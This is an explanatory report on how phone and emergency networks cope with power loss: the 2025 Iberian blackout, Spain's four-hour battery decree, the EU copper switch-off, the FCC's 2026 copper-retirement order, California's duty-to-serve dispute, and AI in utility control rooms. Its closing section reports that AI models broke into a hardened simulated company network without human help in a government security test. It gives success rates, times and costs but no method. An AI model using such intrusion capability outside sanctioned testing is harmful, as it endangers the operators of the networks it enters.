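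Measurements from people's phones show that fewer than 0.1% of Portuguese mobile users had no service before the blackout, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA. That share passed 10% within two hours and peaked at more than one in three late in the evening. GSMA's earlier work on Spain compared similar data with satellite images and found that mobile service failed and recovered in step with the grid.

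| Spanish time | Communications |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid fails and masts switch to batteries |
| Next few hours | Traffic on Portuguese fixed networks almost disappears |
| About 14:30 | More than 10% of Portuguese mobile users have no service |
| Mid-afternoon | About 40% of Spanish mobile users have a consistent data connection, down from over 90% |
| Late evening | More than a third of Portuguese mobile users have no service |
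| Early hours of 29 April | Power is back everywhere |
| During 29 April | Mobile and fibre services work in 90% of Spain |

The Spanish afternoon figure comes from Kehoe, an analyst quoted in TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*. He counted a connection as consistent if it could download at 5 megabits a second and upload at 1. A voice call needs far less, so many of the other 60% could probably still make calls. He also put the Spanish share at 50% by noon, half an hour before the power failed, so his clock times can't be exact. The last row comes from the Spanish prime minister's press conference, transcribed by La Moncloa (2025), and refers to territory, which is a poor guide to how many people had service.

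These figures describe users' experience or coverage. The share of masts that stopped working may have been higher, because their coverage areas overlap.

The differences between companies are good evidence that batteries matter. MEO, the largest Portuguese operator, had installed them widely and kept its service running for longer, according to a study quoted by The Portugal News (2025). Up to 90% of customers of Digi, which had launched in Portugal the previous November, had no mobile coverage for more than 24 hours, which is longer than the power was off. The study attributed this to gaps at several levels of Digi's network, from the masts to the core, so bigger batteries on its masts would probably not have been enough.

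Demand also rose as masts were failing. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that requests on MEO's mobile network more than doubled after the power failed, as people tried to find out what was happening. Heavier use may drain a mast's backup battery faster than usual, and a mast that still has power can be too congested to use.

### Fixed lines, emergency calls and radio

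Cloudflare found that traffic from the main Portuguese internet providers had almost disappeared within hours of the blackout. Home routers had lost power too, so the drop doesn't prove that the fixed networks had failed. Longer-lasting batteries at the exchange would not have helped those households unless they also had a battery for the router.

ANACOM, Portugal's communications regulator, found that access to the emergency number, 112, was "severely restricted on fixed networks" but that 112 could still be reached wherever at least one mobile network was available, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), a news agency report. Mobile phones were therefore a backup for landlines during the first part of the day, but they became less reliable every hour as masts stopped working. By late evening, many people would have had neither a working landline nor a mobile signal.

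Portuguese police, firefighters and ambulance crews share a separate digital radio network called SIRESP. It had problems too, and in July 2025 the interior ministry set up a team to study its urgent replacement, citing weaknesses that the blackout had exposed. Like a mobile phone network, it relies on masts and the links between them. Crews can usually switch their handsets to talk directly to each other, but only over short distances, which is little use to a control room directing ambulances across a city.

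The blackout disrupted Spanish air traffic control even though it had its own backup generators. The control centres in Madrid, Barcelona and Seville receive voice and radar data through outside telecoms companies, and those links failed when the companies' own power ran out. ENAIRE, the state company that runs the centres, restricted traffic and relied on its contingency system until the links gradually came back.

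Many people turned to battery and car radios, and shops in the big cities sold out of portable sets during the afternoon. Both countries had kept their FM stations, so old receivers still worked. But broadcasters could pass on only what they had been told, and some people in Portugal complained that the authorities gave the public almost no guidance. ANACOM recommended a better public warning system and more than one route for 112 calls. It also wanted authorities to have special channels that would stay open in a blackout, Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts* reported.

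ANACOM counted 14.6 million subscribers affected by security incidents in 2025, largely because of the blackout, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). Portugal has fewer than 11 million people, but one person can have several subscriptions or suffer more than one incident. Fixed phone and internet services were the worst affected.

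### What copper could have added

During the blackout, a home on copper would probably have kept its dial tone for longer than a home on fibre, because the exchange powers a corded phone through the copper line. An exchange with four hours of battery power would have kept the phone working until about 16:30 in Spain, or longer with a generator. ANACOM's finding about 112 does not show whether this happened, because it covers fixed networks as one group.

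Few Spanish households could have benefited by then, though. They needed a line on one of the last open exchanges, a phone without a mains plug, and someone to call whose phone also worked. In 1995 a copper line connected its owner to millions of other phones that worked in a power cut, but in 2025 most relatives and neighbours had a fibre phone that was dead or a mobile that might be. This made the line much less useful, even though it had kept its power supply. A call to the emergency services would still have been very useful, provided the emergency centre's own lines were working.

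This weakens the case for keeping copper just for the households that never got round to switching, but not the case for some form of backup. If anything, the blackout supported the Joint Radio Company's 2018 objection to treating mobile phones as the backup for broadband phones.

### Spain proposes four hours

On 2 December 2025, the Spanish government published a draft royal decree that would set a legal minimum for mobile networks. Ministers can approve a royal decree without a vote in parliament. Companies would also have to submit security plans stating how long their equipment could run without mains power, according to the digital ministry (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025).

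The decree's first version required enough backup to give 85% of the population mobile coverage for at least four hours, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto* (2025), an official assessment of the decree's likely effects. Operators could choose which masts, frequencies and technologies to use, including portable masts, and could give priority to places that matter for public services. That flexibility is sensible because it lets a company protect one well-placed mast instead of three that overlap.

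When the ministry first consulted operators in September 2025, most opposed a general duty to install backup power, citing technical, economic and logistical limits, especially at rural sites. Some argued that their networks had coped well in recent crises and wanted any new standard to be a recommendation. Others accepted stronger backup at critical centres if public money helped pay for it and their crews got priority access to essential supplies in an emergency. Satellite and broadcasting companies argued that the plans should include their own technologies.

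The ministry decided recommendations were not enough because it would have had little power to enforce them or check that they were followed. Ofcom later took nearly the opposite approach with British masts.

Spain's competition and telecoms regulator, CNMC (2026), reviewed the draft in March and advised the government to avoid overlap with existing rules on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. After consulting the operators and CNMC, the government cut the population target from 85% to 75%, according to Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage*. In June 2026 the digital minister, Óscar López, called the four hours "a new digital right". Companies would have to cover 50% of the population in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López anuncia que el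 Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026).

The decree set longer times for the parts of the network on which many masts depend. Applied to the blackout of 2025, its minimums would have lasted until these times in Spain:

| Part of the network | Minimum | Would have lasted until |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile coverage for 75% of the population | 4 hours | 16:33 |
| Centres whose failure could affect several regions | 12 hours | 00:33 the next day |
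| Centres whose failure could affect the whole country | 24 hours | 12:33 the next day |

The important centres would have kept running through most or all of the blackout, but the masts could legally have shut down in the middle of the afternoon. Four hours of mobile service would still have given people time to find their children, check on elderly relatives and arrange to get home, though it would have done little for someone who needed to call for help after falling in the dark that evening.

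City masts serve the most people, so the cheapest way for an operator to reach the target of 75% of the population is probably to start with the cities and stop before reaching the villages. If every operator does this, the same quarter of the population, about 12 million people, could lose all their networks together. Dividing the remaining areas among the operators, as Ofcom had considered for Britain, would be more useful for emergency calls.

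The Spanish estimate for carrying out the whole first draft was only €51 million to €73 million, or €1 to €1.50 per person. That is less than a tenth of the cost per person in Britain of Ofcom's cheapest four-hour option. Part of the gap is because the Spanish draft covered 85% of the population, which is much cheaper than covering almost everyone, and Spanish masts may already have had better batteries. The estimate still looks low, and the document containing it was not prepared very carefully. At one point it dates the blackout to October 2025, six months after it happened.

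### Emergency centres and an election

The decree would also have changed how 112 centres connect to the phone network. For the first time in Spanish law, companies that serve the centres would have had to prepare security and resilience plans and provide alternative channels. For example, a centre could have used several operators, or fixed and mobile networks at once. The rule's value would have depended on how carefully someone checked that the alternatives shared no duct or power supply.

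The draft covered companies with at least 500,000 users or more than €50 million in annual revenue, as well as those serving 112 centres and some others. It also gave the most important telecoms sites priority when electricity companies restored power. Priority costs the phone companies nothing and could help more than an extra hour of battery, although engineers cannot freely choose the order in which a whole grid restarts.

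By late October 2026 the European Union had cleared the decree and the cabinet was preparing to approve it. It would let operators share the cost with the companies that own many of their towers, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026). Telefónica and the tower company Cellnex had already extended an agreement on backup power to 3,800 sites, according to a report linked in the same article.

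A general election followed. By early December, the caretaker government, which had limited powers, was not expected to approve the decree, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Las telecos se libran por ahora de instalar baterías en las torres*. More than 19 months after the blackout, the four-hour minimum was still not law. A new government could take up the finished text fairly quickly, but it could also reopen the argument about cost after the public has stopped thinking about the blackout.

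### Why operators still prefer fibre

The operators' main reasons for replacing copper remain strong after the blackout. A copper exchange needs electronics for every line, while one fibre port can serve dozens of homes through unpowered splitters. Fibre also reaches much further, so a company needs fewer exchanges. Telefónica has put the energy saving at about 85%. Fibre is made of glass, so water does not corrode it and thieves have no reason to steal it. Copper theft was common enough that companies asked for tougher penalties during the consultation on the decree.

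The energy figure slightly overstates fibre's advantage because it leaves out equipment that the customer powers. The exchange used to power the phone in a household that wanted only a phone. That household now runs a fibre terminal and a router, which together might use 10 watts, or about 88 kilowatt-hours a year. Most households already had a router for the internet, so the omission matters mainly for the small group that never wanted one.

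An example shows why people can agree about the fault figures and still disagree about copper. Suppose a copper line is out of order for 15 hours in an average year and a fibre line for 10, and a ten-hour blackout happens once in 20 years. Without a battery at home, the fibre phone is out for all ten hours of the blackout. The copper phone is out for six if the exchange has four hours of battery and no generator. Averaged over the 20 years, the copper line is out for 15.3 hours a year and the fibre line for 10.5.

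Fibre does much better on that measure, and a company that looks only at average faults would be right to choose it. But most of the faults in the example affect one house at a time, and the customer can borrow a neighbour's phone. A blackout affects everybody at once, including the neighbour, when more people need help. Batteries for the fibre equipment could also save the four hours that copper saves in the example, and could probably be cheaper than maintaining a second network of wires.

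Batteries do not protect against faults in shared software. In May 2025, weeks after the blackout, the emergency number 112 stopped working in parts of Spain after what was reportedly a network update by Telefónica, according to ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*. There was no power cut. Customers of several companies lost service, so a second phone from a different provider would not necessarily have helped. Nuclear regulators had feared this kind of common-cause failure in the 1990s.

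### The Digital Networks Act

The European Commission wants the rest of the European Union to follow Spain in retiring its copper networks. The Digital Networks Act, which it proposed on 21 January 2026, would end their use by 31 December 2035. A 2024 Commission paper had suggested 2030. TelcoTitans' *EU resetting copper switch-off to ‘mandatory but conditional’ 2035, pressuring slow-mo incumbents* reported the five-year delay from a leaked draft and said the plan was likely to put pressure on companies with a lot of copper left, such as Deutsche Telekom. The deadline should matter little to Spain, which its digital ministry described as a leader in switching off copper when it presented its broadband coverage report in May (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026)).

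Copper networks would close area by area. Countries would identify the areas by mid-2028 and deliver plans for moving customers to fibre by mid-2029. An area would need at least 95% fibre coverage and affordable services, according to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Commission sets out plans to update to EU telecoms rules* (2026).

Law firms describe the 95% condition differently. Clifford Chance attaches it to the 2035 date, which suggests that copper could survive longer where fibre had not arrived. CMS's *The Digital Networks Act* describes a switch-off by area, with exemptions and 2035 as a backstop. On that reading, an area that met the conditions could lose its copper much earlier, and one that never met them might lose it in 2035 unless it qualified for an exemption. The difference matters little for a city but could determine how long a mountain valley keeps its copper.

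Even at 95% coverage, 1,000 homes in a district of 20,000 could be without fibre. They would need another service, probably mobile or satellite. These are likely to be the most remote homes, which are also the most exposed to long power cuts. According to *EU proposes Digital Networks Act*, an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the proposal requires companies to give customers clear and timely information and to keep services running during the change. A customer could receive both and still have a phone that stops working as soon as the power fails.

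The coverage and price conditions don't address electricity supply, so an area could meet both without a backup battery in any home. ANACOM's findings show what can then happen to emergency calls from fixed lines when the power fails. The FCC's 2016 test in the United States had the same weakness. CMS advises companies to start mapping the alarms, lift lines and healthcare devices that depend on copper, and British experience suggests that this is good advice.

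A separate part of the Commission's proposal covers blackouts and other crises. It would require governments and companies to keep networks, including emergency communications, available in a major crisis, according to the European Parliament's online summary, *Digital Networks Act*. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, would adopt a preparedness plan for digital infrastructure across the Union (Wired-Gov, *EU Commission Announces Digital Networks Act Proposal*, 2026).

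A European plan could help countries share equipment and learn from each other's failures. Whether it would keep a particular phone working is less clear, because that depends on the batteries in one house and at one mast. The national plans due in 2029 may be better suited to this. A government could refuse to let an area's copper close until households there could call 112 for a stated number of hours without mains power. Companies would then have to include backup in the cost of the switch, while the copper was still there for comparison.

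The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the act before it becomes law, and they can change its dates and conditions.

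## 2025 and 2026: the United States lifts its conditions on retiring copper

European governments can still require backup power before an area's copper closes, but the main US federal rule on backup power for home phones expired on 1 September 2025. In March 2026, the FCC also made it much easier for companies to end phone service over copper. California has resisted, and in July a federal judge let it keep enforcing its own rules for now.

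### Two protections expire

In November 2025 the FCC voted to delete the expired 2015 rule on backup batteries from the federal code, using a fast procedure for changes it considers routine. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) groups the rule with about 20 other provisions. The deletion was due to take effect 60 days after official publication unless someone filed a significant objection.

The rule had already lapsed, so deleting its text made no practical difference. Since the lapse, companies can still sell batteries, but the rule no longer requires them to offer one or explain what will stop working in a power cut. The FCC's only explanation for the deletion is that the rule "ceased to be effective September 1, 2025". It presented no evidence that customers knew by then what a power cut would disable. A battery bought in 2016 is probably near the end of its life, and its owner no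 longer has a right to a yearly reminder to test it.

The requirement that replacement services work with older alarms and medical monitors also ended in 2025. It had been part of the 2016 replacement test, and the FCC had always described its list of devices as temporary. The alarm industry says about five million alarm panels still dial out over a phone line.

### What companies must now do

The three commissioners adopted the new order unanimously on 26 March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders* (2026). The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) still treats the copper wire and the phone service separately.

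A company that wants to retire copper lines no longer files anything with the FCC. It must post a public notice, for example on its website, and directly notify connected phone companies and 911 service providers at least 90 days ahead, or 15 days if the copper serves no customers. The FCC also stopped publishing its own notices and ended the formal objection process. The agency had received no opposing comments on more than 400 such notices in two years.

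A company still needs permission to end the phone service, but one rule replaces the tests of 2016 and 2018. Approval is automatic if the company certifies that at least one of five kinds of service is available at every location in the area.

| Replacement service | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|
| VoIP from a provider with its own or leased network | Must meet the standard federal definition |
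| Mobile phone service | At least 5 megabits a second down and 1 up |
| Voice service backed by a newer federal rural subsidy | The subsidy must oblige the provider to offer it |
| Another voice service the company already offers | Similar performance in the company's own tests, ordinary calls, 911 |
| A widely available service from another company, such as satellite | Similar performance, ordinary calls, 911 |

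A company can rely on fibre in the town and mobile service in the hills. It can also rely on a phone service that customers can buy only in a bundle with broadband, but its application must state any difference in price.

The FCC's explanation of the rule is inconsistent about how long a company's own existing service must have been available. One paragraph requires six months, while another says 60 days is enough. The rule itself contains neither period.

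### The 911 conditions and the missing battery

None of the five categories requires backup power, in the home or in the network. Two have a condition on emergency calls. The company's existing service qualifies only if it "provides access to 911 and complies with applicable 911 requirements in part 9" of the federal communications rules. The condition for another company's service is the same, except that it uses "supports" instead of "provides". The other three categories have no separate 911 condition, although VoIP, mobile and subsidised providers have 911 duties under other rules.

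Until September 2025, part 9 contained the backup-power rule, so complying with it meant that a home phone company had to offer new customers a battery. Complying with part 9 now protects the route an emergency call takes through the network, but does not help a caller whose router has no electricity.

The FCC considered power cuts and pointed out that VoIP keeps working if the internet service is up and the customer "maintains a backup power supply". This is correct, but it leaves the battery entirely to the customer. The FCC also rightly rejected the claim, made by some of copper's defenders, that copper phones always work in a power cut, because storms bring down the poles that carry both the copper and the electricity.

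The FCC's case for mobile phones is less convincing. As examples of built-in protection, it cited routers that switch to a second mobile network when the main connection fails, and AT&T's advice to call over Wi-Fi when the mobile network is down. Both need electricity at the customer's end, so they are little help when a single power cut has stopped both the router and the mast. The FCC's third example, satellite messaging from a phone, is better because it needs neither the router nor the mast, though it does need a suitable handset and usually a clear view of the sky.

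The order gives more protection to the lines between networks that carry emergency calls to 911 centres. A company that wants to close one must contact the 911 authorities and their suppliers at least 90 days before it applies. Intrado, which runs 911 systems, had asked for 180 days' notice, while USTelecom, the phone companies' trade body, had asked for 30. Intrado warned that uncoordinated closures could cause "catastrophic 911 outages" in places that have not yet moved to newer equipment.

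### Thirty-one days, and closure after a theft

The FCC now applies the same timetable to every company. An application that qualifies is approved automatically on the 31st day after the FCC publishes it, unless officials step in. Companies with market power previously had to wait 60 days in some cases. A company must notify its customers by the time it applies, and the notice must explain how to object. Customers have 15 days from publication to do so, and the FCC is setting up a single docket for their comments.

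Companies can also stop selling traditional phone service to new customers without applying for permission. They have to tell existing customers roughly when they intend to apply to close the service, and what the alternatives are.

Another change covers lines disabled by a storm or theft. A company could already get emergency permission to suspend service for 60 days at a time. Under the new rule, it can make the suspension permanent if it has had no customers or reasonable requests for the service in the previous 60 days and an adequate replacement is available throughout the area.

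The consumer group Public Knowledge and the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, wanted a six-month period and each customer's explicit consent. The FCC refused because some customers would have moved away or would not reply. That is reasonable for an abandoned house, but a long outage can itself leave a line with no customers, as the rule requires, because people with a dead line will find another service and cancel. This adds to the concern from Fire Island that companies may neglect copper they hope to abandon.

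The FCC kept one safeguard here by refusing to fast-track requests for permanent closure made in the first emergency application.

The order took effect on 20 May 2026, but without most of these changes. In its official notice, the FCC delayed the sections on replacement services, automatic approval and emergency closures "indefinitely", until the White House budget office had reviewed the paperwork they would create. Companies already had some of the same relief through two-year waivers that FCC staff granted in March 2025.

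### The FCC's reasons

Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, said that one company was spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a dwindling number of customers. The United States had about 18 million traditional phone lines in mid-2024. If that company had run all of them, it would have spent about $330 a year on each. It must have run fewer, so it spent more than that per line, although some of the copper probably also carries broadband or business data.

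This is a lot of money for a service that few people choose. VoIP's share of fixed voice lines rose from 58% in 2018 to over 79% at the end of 2024, according to the FCC. About three-quarters of adults live in homes with only mobile phones. These figures reflect what people prefer on an ordinary day, and many people may never have compared how the services work in a blackout.

Carr said the vote would free up those billions for modern networks. The FCC acknowledged in a footnote that it cannot tell companies how to spend the savings, and AARP suggested they might go to shareholders. Some of the savings will probably go to new networks, since the companies expect to grow through fibre, but the order does not require a company to build fibre where it retires copper.

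Theft is a newer problem. Before 2022 the FCC had processed only one copper retirement caused by theft, but phone companies filed 11 emergency applications over thefts in 2024 and 19 in 2025. USTelecom counted nearly 6,000 thefts and acts of vandalism nationwide in the second half of 2024, and AT&T reported that thefts in California had risen by more than 3,500% in four years. In Los Angeles, thieves returned to some places while AT&T was still repairing them, and lines that are cut repeatedly are poor backups even if their power supply is good.

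The FCC also argued that copper corrodes and takes longer to repair after a storm than mobile service, which a company can restore with a portable mast. Gomez (2026) agreed in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that copper was ageing, costly and increasingly vulnerable to theft and disaster. The FCC's evidence on weather comes largely from trade bodies and fibre suppliers and does not compare fault rates, but the general point is sound and BT's British figures support it.

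The last reason was that companies hardly used the old tests. The first application under the 2016 test arrived nearly eight years after its adoption, and AT&T needed several months of performance testing to complete it. Companies used the easier 2018 test only eight times in almost seven years. The FCC took this as proof that the tests were confusing and discouraged investment. Low use could also mean that the tests were blocking inadequate replacements, or that companies were not yet ready to close many lines. Public Knowledge supported AT&T's application under the 2016 test, so a careful test did not have to lead to a dispute.

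### What failed at Newark

An air traffic control failure in 2025 seemed to support the view that old copper was itself the weak point. On 28 April, the day of the Iberian blackout, controllers handling flights around Newark airport in New Jersey lost radar and radio contact with aircraft. The radar was out for about 90 seconds, and it failed again for about as long before dawn on 9 May.

The aviation regulator, the FAA, had moved these controllers from Long Island to Philadelphia in July 2024. Their radar data still passed through a processing system in New York and reached Philadelphia over telecoms lines, some of them copper. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the main line had failed in April and the backup line had not taken over. He said the main line failed again on 11 May, but by then a software patch had fixed the switch to the backup.

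On 6 and 7 May, the FAA announced that it planned to replace copper connections with fibre and add three high-capacity links between New York and Philadelphia. It also planned a temporary backup system and a radar-processing hub in Philadelphia, so that the controllers there would no longer depend on the feed from New York.

Replacing the copper was sensible, and the failure is evidence against leaving old lines in critical service. But worn-out wire was not the only problem, since a software patch got the backup line to take over. Two new fibres with the same switching fault could still have left the controllers without radar. The move to Philadelphia had also made them depend on a distant processing system, a design choice unrelated to the cable's age.

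The Newark case provides little evidence about home phones, because its copper carried data between two staffed sites that had their own power and didn't rely on line power. It is more comparable to the backup supplies in Ukraine's control centres, which were present but failed when the operators needed them.

### Objections and answers

Public Knowledge argued that a company could certify a poor service that nobody used. It also said that mobile calls can drop so often that a phone is useless even where it can technically reach 911, and that networks become congested in emergencies. It wanted companies to name the replacement for every address.

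The FCC considered a list of addresses too burdensome, but told companies to break the information down into the smallest practicable areas, such as census blocks. It let officials look more closely at any application that relies on another company's service if that service has few or no customers. It answered concerns about mobile quality by saying that the market had "spoken". That is a weak answer for a house in a valley with poor mobile reception, because most people who have given up their landlines presumably live where their mobiles work.

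NTCA, which represents rural broadband companies, said the federal coverage map was still unreliable in many rural areas. The FCC replied that people were filing far fewer challenges to the map, and that only about 9% of challenges succeeded in the first half of 2025, compared with 81% in the first half of 2022. The map has clearly improved, but it models mobile reception outdoors and in vehicles, not inside homes, where people use landlines.

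Rural counties in California opposed a proposal to drop the requirement to apply for federal permission, calling the change "a direct threat to the safety and connectivity of millions of rural Americans". The FCC largely agreed on this point, accepting that some places still have no alternative to copper, and kept the requirement. The counties also feared that services could close without notice, and the FCC kept the customer notices.

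The alarm industry asked for replacement services to carry alarm signals as uncompressed sound all the way to the monitoring centre, without converting the tones into separate data messages. This would have addressed the faults that have affected British telecare. The FCC said that a new condition would cause delay, that internet-based and mobile alarms were widely available, and that a company relying on someone else's network could not control how that network handled the tones. The last objection is reasonable where another company provides the replacement, but it does not justify exempting a company that moves customers to its own network. The FCC only "encourage[d]" such companies to set their equipment correctly.

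The FCC also answered most of these objections by saying that officials can take an application off the automatic track if customers raise a serious problem. In five years officials removed only 11 applications, nine of them because of a government shutdown, and later approved all 11. This may be because the old tests kept weaker applications away. Under the new rule, more of the checking will depend on customers, who have to notice a problem and write in within 15 days.

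### California's duty to serve

The FCC also asserts in the order that once it has let a company end a service that is at least partly interstate, a state may not enforce a rule that in practice makes the company continue it. The FCC did not rule on any particular state law. It declined USTelecom's request to treat every traditional phone service as partly interstate and will instead decide case by case.

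The biggest test is in California, where one company in each area is the "carrier of last resort" and must provide basic phone service to anyone who asks. In 2023 AT&T asked the California Public Utilities Commission to release it from this duty. The commission refused in June 2024 and opened a review of the rules (CPUC, 2024). More than 5,000 people had sent comments and 5,800 had attended hearings, where most speakers opposed AT&T, according to CWA's *AT&T To Remain Carrier of Last Resort in California*.

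Many were worried about fires. Steve Hogle of Sonoma County told Jefferson Public Radio (2024) that without a copper landline his household would not have known about an extremely serious fire, though one account cannot show how often households rely on copper lines for such warnings.

In February 2026 AT&T reached a partial agreement with the Public Advocates Office, California's official consumer advocate for utilities. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T, Cal Advocates Reach Partial Deal on California Copper Retirement* (2026) reports that their proposal would let companies retire old infrastructure in exchange for commitments to build fibre. Falcon (2026), the office's communications policy manager, put the proposal forward for the regulator to consider. It would secure fibre construction that the federal order leaves to the companies' discretion.

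AT&T says the duty forces it to keep the copper network. The CPUC says its rules do not stop AT&T from retiring copper or building fibre, and notes that in May 2026 the company pledged $19 billion for high-speed internet in the state. That month, the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering AT&T California Attestation and Verification* (2026) ordered AT&T to attest formally to its claim.

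Both positions can be partly right. AT&T can meet the duty with fibre where fibre is worth building. At a remote house, fibre might cost so much that keeping the old copper is the cheapest way to comply, and these are the homes where losing the line would matter most. The FCC anticipated the regulator's argument and said that even a technology-neutral condition cannot remain in force if its practical effect is to keep the old service running.

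AT&T then took the regulator to federal court. In its complaint, AT&T (2026) says the FCC has allowed it to stop signing up new customers for traditional phone service, but that California will not. It also says that copper thefts had caused about 2,000 outages in the state so far that year, and that the network uses over 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The thefts are the more serious point, because the electricity is well under a tenth of 1% of what California uses.

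According to *AT&T Loses Bid to Temporarily Halt California's Enforcement of COLR Obligations* (Casper, 2026), Judge Linda Lopez refused on 16 July 2026 to suspend the state's rules while the case continues. She also allowed consumer advocates, local governments and a telecoms group to join the case. Her decision keeps the duty in place for now but does not settle whether federal law overrides it. Opponents of the FCC's order had 60 days from its publication on 20 April to ask an appeals court to review it, but no court appears to have ruled on the order itself.

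California has another rule that the FCC's reasoning may not cover. In areas with a high risk of fire, phone companies must be able to keep their networks running for 72 hours without mains power. The rule doesn't force a company to keep any service it wants to close, so it could apply to fibre and mobile networks after the copper has gone.

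## 2025 and 2026: AI in control rooms and networks, and what still works without it

California's 72-hour rule deals with the loss of mains power, but a control room that has power can still lose the software its staff rely on, and some of that software is now AI. Much of this AI produces forecasts and recommendations, which staff could do without for a while. AI may matter more to independent backups because it has made attacks on computer networks much easier.

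### Where AI is already at work

Utilities in New York State use AI to inspect facilities, model power cuts and deal with customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Utilities also use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). A bad forecast can waste money or leave too few crews on standby, but it does not open a breaker. The US Department of Energy wants AI closer to the controls and is funding tools that support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*), but this funding does not mean that operators rely on the tools.

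Britain's electricity system operator uses a model developed with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, to predict solar output over the next few hours from satellite images and weather data. Control-room engineers still decide how much spare generation to keep ready. Without the model, they would go back to cruder forecasts and hold more power stations in reserve, which would cost more.

Mobile operators give AI more freedom. Their software predicts when a mast will be quiet and switches off some of its radio equipment to save electricity, usually without human approval. Engineers set the limits and can turn the feature off. If the software stops while the equipment is on, the operator only pays more for electricity, but if the equipment is off, customers may have a slower or weaker signal until an engineer or a simpler program switches it back on.

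By 2025 more than a dozen American 911 centres, including the one for Snohomish County in Washington State, had adopted an AI voice assistant from Aurelian to answer their non-emergency lines. It takes reports of things like noise and bad parking, and passes the caller to a dispatcher if it detects a real emergency. If the assistant stopped, dispatchers would have to answer those calls themselves, as they did before. But centres buy the assistant because they are short of staff, so this fallback gets weaker if a centre then leaves posts unfilled.

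### Three ways to lose a call centre

A 911 centre that uses an AI assistant depends on the AI, ordinary software, power and data links. The old equipment helps when some of these fail, but not when others do.

| What fails | What staff can use | What copper or analogue radio adds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | Dispatchers answer every call | Nothing, because the phones still work |
| The dispatch software | Paper forms, maps and radio | A way to reach crews, if the radio does not run through the failed software |
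| Power or data links | Generators, mobile phones, another centre | Calls and radio contact, while the exchange and transmitter have power |

In the second case, a copper line doesn't help if it ends at the computer that has failed. The centre needs an ordinary phone plugged straight into the line.

Ordinary software can cause a large failure without any AI or power cut. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide and disrupted 911 centres in several American states. Staff had to repair many of the computers in person, one at a time, because they could not receive the corrected update without starting up.

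### What nine agencies recommend

The main official advice on AI in operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning in general, including large language models and AI agents that act on their own. Models used near the equipment are usually predictive, and some modern controllers run small ones that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Language models are mostly used in the business offices.

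The agencies ask operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it;
- keep large language models out of safety decisions;
- decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before the plant stops using it;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include this in safety and incident procedures;
- obtain contracts that let them turn AI features off, and ask whether a product can run without a constant internet connection.

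They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills needed when it fails, and advise that staff learn to check its output against something else, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. A person who approves the AI's recommendations from a screen fed by the same faulty data will probably be misled too, so a meter with its own wires would be a better check.

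The advice on fail-safe mechanisms is weaker because it doesn't require an independent backup. Under the guidance, these mechanisms should revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation, so a company can comply by switching from AI to an ordinary program on the same network. That deals with a bad AI model, but a cyberattack or a failed network could disable both the AI and the program. American nuclear regulators have applied a much stricter test since 1993, asking for a backup that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

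The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how many hours a plant should be able to run without AI.

### Duties to report and duties to override

New York has gone further on disclosure. On 17 September 2026 its utility regulator launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, citing their "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). Reporting does not oblige them to keep a fallback, but the reports could be valuable if the regulator asks what staff would use if each system stopped.

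One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility that cannot do this might also fail to notice that AI had contributed to an outage.

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on human override that do not apply yet. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, water or critical digital infrastructure, or when it sorts emergency calls or dispatches crews. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make such systems robust, but does not require those plans to work without software. A forecasting tool that only advises engineers may not count as a safety component.

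### What cheaper attacks change

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had not planted a way in for them to find, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. It spent five months building the network and followed many of the usual recommendations for defending one. These are the results given by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

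| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

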